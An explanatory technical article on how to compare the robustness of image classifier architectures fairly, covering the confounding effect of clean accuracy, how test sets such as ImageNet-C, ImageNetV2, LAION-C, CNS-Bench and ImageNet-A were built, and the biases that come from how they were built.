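# Comparing the robustness and accuracy of image classifier architectures fairly

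## What is compared, and how accuracy is measured

Image classification means giving an image one label from a fixed list. Neural networks learn to do this from labelled examples, and for about a decade researchers ranked them mainly by how many new images of the same kind they labelled correctly. In practice, networks are often used on images that differ from the training examples, such as foggy scenes, hand drawings or photographs taken from unusual angles. Researchers call a systematic difference between training and test images a distribution shift, and they call a network robust if it remains accurate under one.

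Many studies compare network designs, or architectures, to find which is the most robust. The candidates are convolutional networks, which dominated the field until about 2020; vision transformers, which then challenged them; state-space models for image classification, which appeared in large numbers in 2024; and small efficient networks for phones and similar hardware. The studies reach different conclusions, partly because they measure different things and partly because the networks they compare differ in much more than architecture.

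### ImageNet-1k and its accuracy scores

Nearly all of this work starts from ImageNet-1k, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes that was used in a yearly contest from 2010 to 2017. The organisers gathered candidate images from Flickr and search engines and paid online workers to vote on whether each one showed the intended object (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, 2014). Since 2012 the collection has held 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images (50 per class) and 100,000 test images. Because the organisers kept back the test labels, researchers began scoring networks on the validation images. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014), which introduced the widely used VGG networks, did so for most of its experiments. Clean accuracy is the share of the 50,000 validation images that a network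 classifies correctly.

"Correctly" needs a definition, because each image carries one label even if it shows several things. Russakovsky and colleagues give the case of a picture with a strawberry and an apple in it, labelled "strawberry": a network has no way to tell which fruit to name. The contest therefore allowed five answers. A network produces a score for every class; let $c_{i1}, c_{i2}, \dots$ be the classes for image $i$ in descending order of score, and $C_i$ the true label. Then, over $N$ images,

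$$\text{top-}k\text{ accuracy}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\,C_i\in\{c_{i1},\dots,c_{ik}\}\,\big].$$

Top-1 accuracy counts a prediction as correct only if the highest-scored class matches the label, while top-5 accuracy counts it as correct if the label is among the five highest-scored classes. The choice made no difference to the ranking in the early contests, so the organisers used only top-5 from 2012. The winning top-5 error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017, according to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). When errors are that low, top-5 accuracy separates networks poorly. Robustness studies now mostly use top-1.

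Shifted accuracy is calculated with the same formula, but on a test set whose images differ systematically from the training images. Some of these test sets cover only part of the 1,000 classes. A fair comparison then requires calculating clean accuracy over the same classes, as in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020).

### Four families of network

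A convolutional network (CNN) slides small filters, often three pixels square, across the image. A filter computes the same weighted sum at every position, so a pattern produces the same response wherever it appears, and each output depends only on a small neighbourhood. Later layers combine these outputs over wider and wider areas. These properties suit photographs, and a CNN does not have to learn them from data. But the small neighbourhoods may make it less robust, because they favour texture over overall shape. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos and Michaelis (2018) gave ResNet-50, a standard CNN, a picture of a cat with the skin of an elephant. The network assigned 63.9% of its confidence to Indian elephant and nearly all the rest to a lemur and a swan. A classifier that relies on texture in this way should do badly on sketches, where the texture is gone.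 But the same ResNet-50 learned to rely on shape when the researchers trained it on a version of ImageNet with scrambled textures, so convolution alone cannot explain the preference for texture.

A vision transformer (ViT) first cuts the image into patches. In the original design, from *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), each patch is 16 pixels square, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels yields 196 patches. The network turns each patch into a vector, adds a code for its position, and then applies layers of self-attention. Each layer replaces the vector of patch $i$ with a weighted mixture, $\sum_j a_{ij}v_j$, of contributions from all the patches, with the weights $a_{ij}$ computed from the patches' contents. The design builds in very little about the two-dimensional layout of images, so it needs a lot of training data. With ImageNet-1k alone and no strong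 regularisation (measures against overfitting), these transformers were a few percentage points less accurate than ResNets of similar size, and they matched or beat them only after training on 14 million to 300 million images.

The argument that transformers are more robust rests on those content-dependent weights. A convolutional filter is the same for every input, whereas attention can shift weight from damaged regions to intact ones. Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues tested this in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (2021) by blacking out random patches of images. With half of the image gone, the small transformer DeiT-S was still about 70% accurate, while the accuracy of ResNet-50, which is about the same size, fell to 0.1%.

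That gap is large but probably misleading. Vishniakov, Shen and Liu (2024) point out in *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* that ResNet dates from 2015 and usually comes with an older style of training. They prefer to compare the transformer with ConvNeXt, a CNN from 2022 with modern design and training. Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2024) later tested all three under occlusion in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models*. On their 5,000 images, a level of occlusion that cut ResNet-50's accuracy from 96.70% to 2.43% left ConvNeXt-B at 88.76% and ViT-B at 89.21%. The transformer had a larger lead among smaller models, with 85.10% for ViT-S and 70.07% for ConvNeXt-T. Even so, most of the original gap is between an old CNN and newer networks of both kinds.

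State-space models also work on patches but read them in sequence. At step $t$ the network updates a hidden state $h_t$ from the previous state and the current patch $x_t$, and computes its output from that state:

$$h_t=\bar{A}h_{t-1}+\bar{B}x_t,\qquad y_t=Ch_t.$$

In Mamba, the best-known design, some of these coefficients depend on the input, so the network can keep some patches in the state and let others fade. Because an image has no natural reading order, *VMamba* (2024) scans the patches by row and by column, in both directions, and merges the four results. Each patch receives information about the others only through the compressed state, so the amount of computation is proportional to the number of patches. Self-attention compares every patch with every other, so its computation grows with the square of that number.

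Predictions about Mamba's robustness differed. Malik and colleagues thought that selective updating might help a network cope with disturbances, but compression loses information. *RNN as Linear Transformer* (2025) connects robustness to the rank of the operation that mixes patches (roughly, how many independent patterns of mixing it can express), and so predicts that Mamba is less robust than full attention but more robust than a simplified "linear" attention. After all three kinds of network had the same self-supervised pretraining (training without labels), their accuracies on several shifted test sets followed that order.

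Efficient architectures are designed to have few parameters, use few arithmetic operations or respond quickly, and they do this through different mechanisms. *Beyond ImageNet* (2025) includes CNNs such as MobileNet and ShuffleNet in this group, as well as hybrids such as MobileViT, which adds lightweight attention layers. *EfficientVMamba* (2024) combines convolution with a state-space scan. MobileNet reduces computation in a typical way, by splitting convolution into two steps. One step filters each channel of the image representation separately, and the other mixes the channels at each position. For a three-by-three filter with 256 input and 256 output channels, an ordinary convolution needs 589,824 multiplications per position, while the split version needs 67,840.

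People usually expect such small networks to be fragile. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) compared 326 models and found that those with more parameters tended to be more robust on images from other domains. But larger networks also tend to have higher clean accuracy, and Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) warn in *CNS-Bench* that this accounts for part of their apparent robustness.

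### Kinds of shift

A corruption is a simple alteration of an existing photograph, such as random noise, blur, artificial fog, or heavy JPEG compression. Researchers can apply it to any image at any strength, and the correct label stays the same unless the damage is extreme.

Some test sets consist of new, unaltered photographs of the same classes. Researchers collect them either by repeating the original procedure as closely as possible or by deliberately seeking out unusual rooms and viewpoints. The difference from the training images may be hard to describe, which is much of the reason for testing it. Taori and colleagues call shifts natural when they use only unmodified images and synthetic when someone has edited the images to test robustness.

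Style changes replace the photograph with a painting, a pencil sketch, a cartoon or a plush toy. A test set may contain real drawings from the web or photographs that an algorithm has restyled. More recently, Dünkel and colleagues used a text-to-image model to generate images with 14 shifts of style and weather, each at several strengths.

Adversarial attacks test each network on images altered for that network, whereas the other kinds of shift use the same images for every network. The attacker uses the network to compute a change to the image, usually too small for a person to notice, that pushes the network towards a wrong answer. In one of the settings Taori and colleagues used, no pixel value changed by more than 2 parts in 255.

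Robustness to one kind of shift is weak evidence of robustness to another. Taori and colleagues tested 204 models under 213 conditions and found that robustness to synthetic shifts at best weakly predicted robustness to natural ones. Hesse and colleagues found no statistically significant correlation between resistance to attacks and robustness to either corruptions or domain changes.

### Performing best and losing least

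Take two invented networks and one shifted test set.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Points lost | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76% | 50% | 26 | 65.8% |
| B | 84% | 56% | 28 | 66.7% |

B wins under shift by six points, and a paper introducing B would probably report this as a gain in robustness. Yet B was already eight points ahead on clean images. Writing $C$ for clean accuracy, $S$ for shifted accuracy and $L=C-S$ for the points lost,

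$$S_B-S_A=(C_B-C_A)-(L_B-L_A)=8-2=6.$$

B's whole lead comes from its higher clean accuracy, and it lost slightly more points under the shift than A did. Taori and colleagues call clean accuracy a confounder because it raises shifted accuracy whether or not the network has any special resistance to the shift.

"More robust" can mean more accurate under the shift, and by that measure B is the more robust network. Someone choosing a network for a known shift needs only this comparison and can ignore the size of the drop. "More robust" can also mean losing less accuracy under the shift. This matters to anyone who wants to credit an architecture with robustness, and to users who don't know how severe conditions will get, because a network that degrades gently may be the safer choice even if its overall score is lower.

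Minimising the loss of accuracy is a poor goal by itself, because a program that gives every image the same label scores 0.1% on both ImageNet-1k and any shifted set with the same balanced classes, and so loses nothing. It also isn't obvious how to measure the loss. A loses fewer percentage points, but B keeps a larger share of its accuracy (the retention ratio). Comparing each network's shifted accuracy with that of other networks with the same clean accuracy (effective robustness) could favour either.

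A real network can also be more accurate than another but less robust. In tests by Dünkel and colleagues, ConvNeXt had higher clean accuracy than DeiT3, a vision transformer with a modern training recipe, but lost more of it under shift.

### The choices inside a comparison

Any published ranking of architectures depends on six choices, and its authors may have made some of them only by default.

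- Which models stand for each family. ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt are both CNNs, with very different results in the occlusion tests.
- How those models were trained, and on what data. Dünkel and colleagues summed each network's losses over all strengths of shift and divided by the losses of AlexNet, a CNN from 2012. An older ViT scored 0.926 and DeiT3, with essentially the same architecture, 0.610 (lower is better). ConvNeXt scored 0.686, so the recipe decides whether the transformer beats it.
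- Preprocessing, meaning the resizing, cropping and scaling of an image before it enters the network. Dosovitskiy and colleagues fine-tuned their large transformers on images 512 or 518 pixels wide to get their best ImageNet results, well above the common 224.
- The test set, including its severity. On painting-style images from Dünkel and colleagues, the older ViT led the other architectures when the shift was mild and trailed them when it was strong.
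- Normalisation: whether to report shifted accuracy as it stands or to adjust it for clean accuracy, and by what formula.
- Aggregation over test sets. *CLIMP* (2026), a study of image encoders trained on captioned pictures, averages five sets, and its best state-space version beats the best transformer by 2.0 points. That makes 10 points in total over the five sets, and at least 8 of them come from a single one, ImageNet-O. On two of the other four the transformer is ahead.

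## How robustness test sets and their variants are built

Researchers who compare architectures usually download existing test sets, such as ImageNet-C, ImageNetV2 or ImageNet-R, and report an accuracy for each. The makers of these sets chose which images to keep, how strongly to distort them and which classes to include. Some of those choices change scores by as much as the difference between an old network and a new one.

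### ImageNet-C

In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) built ImageNet-C by running 15 distortion programs over the ImageNet validation images. Three add noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse), four blur the image (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom), four imitate weather or daylight (snow, frost, fog and brightness), and four are digital (contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression). Each program runs at five severities, producing 75 distorted copies of the 50,000-image set. There is some randomness within each severity, so the fog, for example, differs from image to image.

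Each distorted image has a clean version with the same label, so a drop in accuracy comes from the corruption and not from a change of objects. Results are usually averaged over all 15 corruption types, often as a mean corruption error, which first divides the network's error on each type by AlexNet's. Three of the 15 types are pixel noise, so a network that resists only noise still does well on a fifth of the test.

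The benchmark's rules discourage training on the 15 test corruptions, since the aim is to measure how well networks handle corruptions they weren't trained on. The rules allow training with other distortions and give uniform noise as an example. Uniform noise isn't one of the test corruptions, but it looks a lot like Gaussian noise, which is.

### Training images that resemble the test

Most networks train on randomly altered copies of their training images, a practice called augmentation. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) investigated what happens when these copies resemble the test images. In a first experiment on small images, they trained networks with various augmentations other than motion blur, then tested them on motion blur. Augmentations that moved or bent the picture helped a great deal, while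 colour changes did not help. Moving the picture helped because the augmentation method overlays several shifted copies of an image, which makes the result look blurred.

To measure such resemblance, they described each alteration $t$ by the average change it causes in the last hidden layer of a trained network, $f(t)=\mathbb{E}_x[\hat f(t(x))-\hat f(x)]$. The distance from an augmentation scheme to a corruption is then the distance from the corruption's average to the nearest of many sampled augmentations $a$:

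$$d=\min_{a}\big\lVert f(a)-\mathbb{E}_c[f(c)]\big\rVert .$$

The distance is measured to the nearest sample rather than the average one, because a network needs very few similar examples to reduce its error on a corruption. When a network was trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, its error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it. Across 512 augmentation schemes, smaller distances went with lower error, and the rank correlation was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruption types.

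This suggested that some gains on ImageNet-C would vanish on a different set of corruptions, so Mintun and colleagues built one. They wrote 30 new corruptions and selected the ten furthest from ImageNet-C that kept the error of a ResNet-50 with standard augmentation about the same on both sets. They fixed this procedure before looking at how other augmentations performed. The new set, ImageNet-C-bar, includes sparkles, checkerboards and wave patterns. The table gives the errors of ResNet-50 in per cent and the gains over standard augmentation in points.

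| Augmentation | Error, ImageNet-C | Error, ImageNet-C-bar | Gain, ImageNet-C | Gain, ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian adds square patches of Gaussian noise to training images, and AugMix blends several common alterations. The two perform almost equally well on ImageNet-C. On ImageNet-C-bar, AugMix leads by more than four points, and Patch Gaussian loses nearly all of the advantage over standard training that it had on ImageNet-C. The small gains that AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian still show on ImageNet-C-bar depend on which corruptions are included. Without two of the ten corruptions, their errors are 57.3% and 57.2%, compared with 57.4% for standard training.

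All the rows in the table have the same architecture. If a paper compared a transformer trained with something like Patch Gaussian to a CNN trained without it, the transformer could lead by almost nine points on ImageNet-C because of the augmentation rather than attention. Networks that rely less on augmentation don't show this pattern. Mintun and colleagues tested a small vision transformer and ResNeSt-50, a later relative of ResNet-50, and found errors of 44.5% and 44.4% on ImageNet-C. On ImageNet-C-bar, the errors were 41.1% and 41.6%, so the two networks remained nearly tied when the corruptions changed.

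The published ImageNet-C files are JPEGs, so an image with added noise is also slightly compressed. Mintun and colleagues applied all corruptions in memory, without saving files, and warn that this can affect results, especially for fine-grained corruptions. Scores from the two procedures therefore aren't directly comparable.

### Corruptions that follow the scene

The programs behind ImageNet-C treat an image as a flat sheet. Real fog hides distant things more than near ones, and a moving camera blurs near objects more than far ones. Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, therefore designed 20 corruptions, most of which use the geometry of the scene. For fog, they compute each pixel $x$ as

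$$I(x)=R(x)\,t(x)+A\,\big(1-t(x)\big),\qquad t(x)=e^{-\beta d(x)},$$

where $R$ is the clean image, $A$ the light of the fog, $d$ the distance from the camera and $\beta$ the thickness of the fog. With $\beta=0.1$ per metre, a dog two metres away keeps 82% of its original light and a tree 20 metres away keeps 14%. A classifier that relies on the background would suffer more from this fog than one that looks at the dog.

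Where a corruption has a counterpart in ImageNet-C, Kar and colleagues adjusted its five severity levels so that its images differ from the originals as much, on average, as the counterpart's do by a standard similarity score. This makes the two benchmarks comparable in strength, at least by that score.

ImageNet photographs have no depth measurements, so the ImageNet version relies on another network to estimate depth. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) lists only 12 of the 20 corruption types for this version. The missing eight include changes of viewpoint and objects that hide one another, which require a full 3D model of the scene. 2D image processing imitates these shifts worst, and a good score on the ImageNet version is little evidence that a classifier can handle them.

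### The three versions of ImageNetV2

ImageNetV2 consists of new photographs that its makers tried to keep as ordinary as possible. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) searched Flickr as ImageNet's organisers had, and only considered uploads from a similar period. They then showed the candidates to paid online workers in grids of 48, mixed with some original validation images, and asked them to select every image that contained a given class. At least ten workers saw each image, and the share who selected it is called its selection frequency.

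The researchers drew three test sets from this one pool, each with ten images per class for all 1,000 classes. The table shows the change in accuracy from the original validation images, in percentage points, averaged over the networks they tested.

| Version | How they chose the ten images | Mean selection frequency | Top-1 change | Top-5 change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MatchedFrequency | To match the selection frequencies of the original images in that class | 0.73 | −11.8 | −8.2 |
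| Threshold0.7 | From all images with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 | −1.2 |
| TopImages | The ten with the highest frequency | 0.93 | +2.1 | +1.8 |

The researchers also checked all three sets by hand and removed mislabelled images, so wrong labels explain little of this. Yet top-1 accuracy still differs by 13.9 points between the easiest and the hardest version. On the original images, nearly all the post-AlexNet CNNs they tested have accuracies within about 14 points of each other. The choice of version therefore affects measured accuracy about as much as the choice between a CNN from 2014 and one from 2018.

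In most papers, "ImageNetV2" with no variant named means MatchedFrequency. Comparing one network's score from such a paper with another network's score on TopImages is meaningless. Dividing each score by the network's clean accuracy doesn't fix this, because the average network's accuracy is higher on TopImages than its clean accuracy.

Within a single version, the order of the networks changes much less than their scores. On MatchedFrequency, the most accurate network fell to third place, the fourth rose to first, and ResNet-152 stayed in 21st. The accuracies lay close to the straight line $S=1.11\,C-20.2$, where $C$ is clean accuracy and $S$ is accuracy on MatchedFrequency, both in per cent. On this line, a network with a clean accuracy of 76% loses 11.8 points and one with 84% loses 11.0, so more accurate networks would be slightly more robust. This evidence predates vision transformers,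 and the next finding casts doubt on the slope.

### Why the matched version turned out harder

Every network does worse on MatchedFrequency than on the original images, even though its images are slightly clearer by the workers' votes, with a mean selection frequency of 0.73 against 0.71. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop to the matching procedure.

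Ten votes are a rough estimate of how many people in general would select an image. Take two images that each got seven votes out of ten, one from the new Flickr pool and one from ImageNet. The Flickr pool contains many doubtful images, so this one is quite likely a poor image that had lucky votes. The ImageNet picture had already passed one selection years before, so it is more likely a good image with unlucky votes. If $s$ is the true selection frequency and $\hat s$ the measured one, Bayes' rule gives

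$$p(s\mid\hat s)=\frac{p(s)\,p(\hat s\mid s)}{p(\hat s)},$$

and the two images share $\hat s$ but have a different $p(s)$, because they come from different pools. Matching treats them as equals. Over thousands of images, the new set fills up with pictures that are harder than their votes suggest.

Engstrom and colleagues analyzed a simplified case in which the true selection frequencies in both pools follow beta distributions, with parameters $(\alpha+1,\beta)$ for ImageNet and $(\alpha,\beta)$ for Flickr. With $n$ votes per image, a share $n/(n+\alpha+\beta)$ of the matched set follows the ImageNet distribution, as intended, and the rest follows the distribution of the unfiltered Flickr pool. For $\alpha=\beta=2$ and ten votes, the rest is 29% of the set. Collecting more votes reduces this share but never eliminates it.

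The real data support this account. When Engstrom and colleagues collected 40 new votes per image, the mean selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the MatchedFrequency images, which reverses the earlier order. When they repeated the original matching with five votes per image instead of ten, the accuracy gap grew from 12 points to 14, as expected if noise in the votes causes the gap.

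They then estimated how accurate the networks would be if the true selection frequencies matched. The uncorrected gap in their sample was 11.7 points. Reweighting the images by the new votes reduced it to 5.7 points. Correcting for the remaining noise with a standard method, the jackknife, reduced it to 4.6, and using an explicit statistical model of the voting reduced it to 3.6 ± 1.5. By the last estimate, the bias accounts for 8.1 of the 11.7 points, or about 70%. That figure depends on the model's assumptions, but even the crudest method removes about half of the gap.

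The slope of the line also fell, from 1.13 to 1.01, with an uncertainty of 0.09. A slope of 1 means all networks lose the same number of points, so the apparent extra robustness of more accurate networks may result from the matching. MatchedFrequency is still a legitimate test for ranking networks, but it mostly measures how well they classify less obvious pictures of the usual kind.

### Renditions, sketches and household objects

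Several popular test sets contain drawings or paintings, which ImageNet's organisers told their workers to leave out. One contains photographs that few people would upload to Flickr.

| Test set | Content | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 renditions, such as paintings, sculptures, toys and tattoos | 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | About 50,000 black-and-white sketches | All 1,000 |
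| Stylized-ImageNet | ImageNet photographs that an algorithm has repainted in the style of various paintings | All 1,000 |
| ObjectNet | 50,000 photographs of household objects with varied backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints | 313, of which 113 overlap with ImageNet |

Stylized-ImageNet, which was used to train ResNet-50 to rely on shape, scrambles the textures of the original photographs but keeps their outlines, so a fall in accuracy is evidence about texture specifically. Results on ImageNet-R are less specific because, as Dünkel and colleagues point out, its renditions also differ from photographs in shape and perspective, sometimes heavily. A network that handles cartoon colours well may still fail on a cartoon dog that has enormous eyes and stands on two legs.

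ObjectNet shows objects outside their usual surroundings. Its makers paid people to photograph things in their own homes following instructions, such as placing a chair on its side in a bathroom. ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Hard also consist largely of natural photographs, but their makers kept images that particular networks had misclassified, which causes problems.

### Training data that already contains the shift

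A sketch is a new kind of image for a network trained only on ImageNet-1k. Many recent networks, however, have trained on LAION, a family of datasets of captioned pictures from the web, where sketches are common, as are blurred, noisy and badly compressed photographs. For *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and easily found pictures with similar corruptions. For styles, they rely on earlier work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who found that the common rendition test sets overlap with LAION-400M.

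Training on pictures in the styles of ImageNet-R can raise a classifier's score on that test set without any change to its architecture. Dünkel and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 further on a mixture of half ImageNet photographs and half generated pictures, many of them in styles borrowed from ImageNet-R. Its accuracy on ImageNet-R rose from 27.3% to 37.6%, while its clean accuracy fell from 80.2% to 78.1%. A ten-point gain on ImageNet-R is large enough to decide many comparisons of architectures.

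Li and colleagues responded with a benchmark of distortions that hardly occur on the web. LAION-C has six of them, each at five strengths:

- Mosaic replaces each tile of the picture with another small picture of similar colour.
- Glitched shifts horizontal strips sideways and separates the colour channels.
- Vertical Lines redraws the picture in short bent strokes.
- Geometric Shapes and Stickers cover it with figures or with patches from other photographs.
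- Luminance Checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate squares.

The researchers applied these to 273 validation images from each of 16 broad categories, such as dog, boat and tool. Together, the categories contain 285 ImageNet classes.

Li and colleagues argue that LAION-C is less familiar to these networks than ImageNet-C. They measured FID, a standard distance between image collections that compares the features a network extracts from each. The distance was about 70 between LAION and LAION-C, and about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C. They also point out that networks do much worse on LAION-C. This is a weaker argument, because a test can be hard without being unfamiliar, and they had tuned the highest strength of each distortion until either people or a ViT-B could do no better than guess.

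Exposure doesn't seem to explain all of the results. The best network, a large transformer called EVA, scored 67.5%, while the best human observer scored 55.2%. Li and colleagues suspect that networks use parts of the background that people ignore, an ability that would still be useful on unfamiliar images. Training on web data didn't guarantee a high score either. A ViT-B first trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger relative of ImageNet-1k, scored 47.1%. Two "base"-size networks first trained on LAION did worse, with a ConvNeXt-B scoring 42.3% and a ViT-B scoring 36.4%. The LAION-trained ViT-B cuts images into larger patches, which may explain part of its lower score.

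This study includes an unusually well-matched pair of networks, a huge ViT and a huge ConvNeXt that both started from LAION and have a clean accuracy of 88.6%, although their later training differs. The ViT scores higher on LAION-C overall, 57.3% to 54.8%, and leads on three of the six distortions by 3.8 to 12.2 points. ConvNeXt leads on the other three, Mosaic, Vertical Lines and Glitched, by 2.0 to 7.8 points. Replacing one distortion that favors the ViT with another that favors ConvNeXt could easily have reversed the overall result.

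### Shifts of adjustable strength

Corruptions come in degrees, while a picture in ImageNet-R is simply a painting or a toy. CNS-Bench, by Dünkel and colleagues, makes style and weather adjustable too, using the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion. For each class and shift, the researchers trained a small addition to the weights of that network and scaled it by a factor $s$:

$$\theta^{*}=\theta+s\,\theta_{\text{LoRA}} .$$

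With $s=0$ the network generates an ordinary red fox, and as $s$ increases, snow hides more and more of the fox. The benchmark uses six values of $s$, from 0 to 2.5. It applies the addition only during the last three quarters of generation, when the image's layout is already settled, so the six versions show much the same scene.

At high shift values, a picture sometimes no longer shows its class, such as a fox. An automatic filter therefore compares each picture with its class name and with its unshifted version, and it discarded more than half of the 420,000 pictures. On pictures that people had labelled, it caught 88% of those that no longer showed their class and wrongly removed 12% of those that did. A simpler filter, which compared pictures only with text, wrongly removed 36%. Many of these were difficult, and without them ResNet-50 looked more robust than it was. The chosen filter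 may also be biased, because it uses the image encoders CLIP and DINOv2, and the ranking includes networks from both families.

The order of the architectures can change with the strength of the shift, as the older ViT's results on paintings showed, though for cartoons it stays the same at every strength. Dünkel and colleagues also saw it change across seven levels of the contrast corruption from ImageNet-C. Averaged over all 14 shifts, ConvNeXt-B's accuracy starts at 93% and the transformer DeiT3-B's at 91%, but both are at 79% at the greatest strength. The state-space model VMamba did best on the summed losses relative to AlexNet's, with 0.574, slightly ahead of DeiT3, but a single sum can't show where two accuracy curves cross.

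However, a classifier's lead at the mild end of the scale deserves little weight, because it mostly reflects better accuracy on ordinary pictures. At $s=1$, people could clearly identify the shift in only 24% of the pictures, compared with 84% at $s=2.5$.

### Matching the classes and the permitted answers

Many networks fail suddenly on the cartoon images in CNS-Bench at around $s=1.5$. Dünkel and colleagues suggest that the networks may begin to classify these images as "comic book", which is an ImageNet class. Networks can choose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes, but "comic book" is not one of the 100 classes in CNS-Bench, so this answer is always wrong.

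Other evaluations forbid such answers. They ignore the scores of all classes outside the test set and take the highest of the rest, a step known as output masking. Masking can never turn a right answer into a wrong one, since a class with the highest score out of 1,000 also has the highest score out of any 200 that include it. If $K$ is the set of permitted classes,

$$S_{\text{masked}}=S_{\text{unmasked}}+r,$$

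where $r$ is the share of images for which the true class comes first within $K$ but some class outside $K$ scores higher. The size of $r$ varies from network to network. Imagine that network A has 60% of the images right without masking and network B has 62%. If A's mistakes often fall outside $K$, with $r=8$ points, and B's seldom do, with $r=3$, then masking puts A ahead by 68% to 65%. Neither convention is wrong, but a table that mixes them is.

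Clean accuracy needs the same care, because some classes are easier than others. Let $C$ be clean accuracy over all 1,000 classes, $C_K$ clean accuracy over the classes in the test set, and $S_K$ shifted accuracy. Then

$$C-S_K=(C_K-S_K)+(C-C_K).$$

The first term on the right is the drop in score due to the shift. The second comes from subtracting a score on 200 classes from the usual score on 1,000 classes, and is unrelated to the shift.

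Two networks tested in CNS-Bench show how misleading it can be to measure the effect of a shift against accuracy on the ImageNet validation set. ConvNeXt-B scores 83.8% on the validation set and 79% under the strongest shift, an apparent loss of about 5 points. A ResNet-50 trained by the CLIP method, on captioned pictures, scores 55.0% and 67%, an apparent gain of 12 points. But on CNS-Bench's own unshifted pictures, the two networks score 93% and 81%, so each loses about 14 points. The difference between the validation and unshifted scores reflects more than the choice of classes, since the unshifted pictures are also artificial and filtered.

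Networks tested on LAION-C choose among 16 categories, and the score of a category is the average probability of its ImageNet classes. Their accuracy should therefore be compared with clean accuracy on the same 16 categories, not on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The huge ViT has a clean accuracy of 99.8% with 16 categories and 88.6% with 1,000 classes. Its 57.3% on LAION-C is thus a loss of 42.5 points, rather than the 31.3 points obtained from the better-known 1,000-class accuracy.

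A test set that covers few classes can still give a fair estimate of how much accuracy drops under a shift, if the baseline accuracy is measured on the same classes. Dünkel and colleagues checked this for ResNet-50 by generating snow and cartoon pictures for all 1,000 classes. Accuracy on the unshifted pictures was higher for their selection of 100 classes than for all 1,000, but under the two shifts it dropped by about the same amount for both sets of classes.

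## Test sets made from model failures, and wrong labels

Another way to build a difficult test set is to run classifiers over a large pool of images and keep the ones they get wrong. ImageNet-A, ImageNet-Hard and ImageNet-D were all built this way. Along with truly hard images, this method collects images that the classifiers got wrong because of their own quirks and images with wrong labels, for which even a correct prediction counts as an error.

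### The ImageNet-A filter

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, looked for natural photographs that people recognise and classifiers don't. They chose 200 ImageNet classes that differ enough for a mix-up to be embarrassing, such as calling a Persian cat a candle. Then they went through these steps:

1. They downloaded pictures tagged with these classes from Flickr, the wildlife site iNaturalist and the search engine DuckDuckGo.
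2. They ran two ResNet-50 networks on ten crops of each picture. They had fine-tuned one network on the 200 classes and limited the other to those 200 answers. If any crop led to a correct answer, they deleted the picture.
3. They also deleted it if either network gave the correct class more than 15% confidence.
4. They capped each type of mistake, such as lynx for Persian cat, at 15 pictures.
5. From what remained, they picked clear pictures of a single class by hand.

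For dragonflies, they started with 81,413 pictures. The ResNet-50 filter left 8,925, the cap left 1,452, and they chose 80 of those. The finished set has 7,500 images, and they estimate that people classify about 90% of them correctly.

Deleting everything that one network gets right also affects how other networks compare. Let $a_S$ be the accuracy of the screening network $S$ on the candidate pool, $a_M$ the accuracy of another network $M$, and $b$ the share of images that both get right. On the images that survive, $M$ has an accuracy of

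$$\frac{a_M-b}{1-a_S},$$

and $S$ has an accuracy of zero. Suppose that $S$, $M$ and a third network $N$ each classify 76% of the pool correctly. If $S$ and $M$ are both right on 70% of it, $M$ scores 6/24, or 25%. If $S$ and $N$ are both right on 74%, $N$ scores 2/24, or about 8%. $M$ and $N$ are equally accurate, but $N$ makes nearly the same mistakes as $S$ and so shares its handicap. Had the makers screened with $M$ instead, $M$ would score zero and $S$ 25%.

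A table in *ImageNet-Hard* (Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) shows the handicap in real networks. Its last column counts an image as correct if the network correctly classifies at least one of 324 crops of different sizes and positions.

| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | ImageNet-A (%) | ImageNet-A, any of 324 crops (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3-Small | 67.42 | 2.73 | 57.53 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.74 | 0.17 | 66.15 |
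| ViT-B/32 | 75.75 | 9.51 | 77.77 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 77.69 | 7.01 | 69.20 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 83.49 | 33.99 | 87.16 |
| Swin-B (a transformer) | 83.37 | 34.87 | 88.15 |

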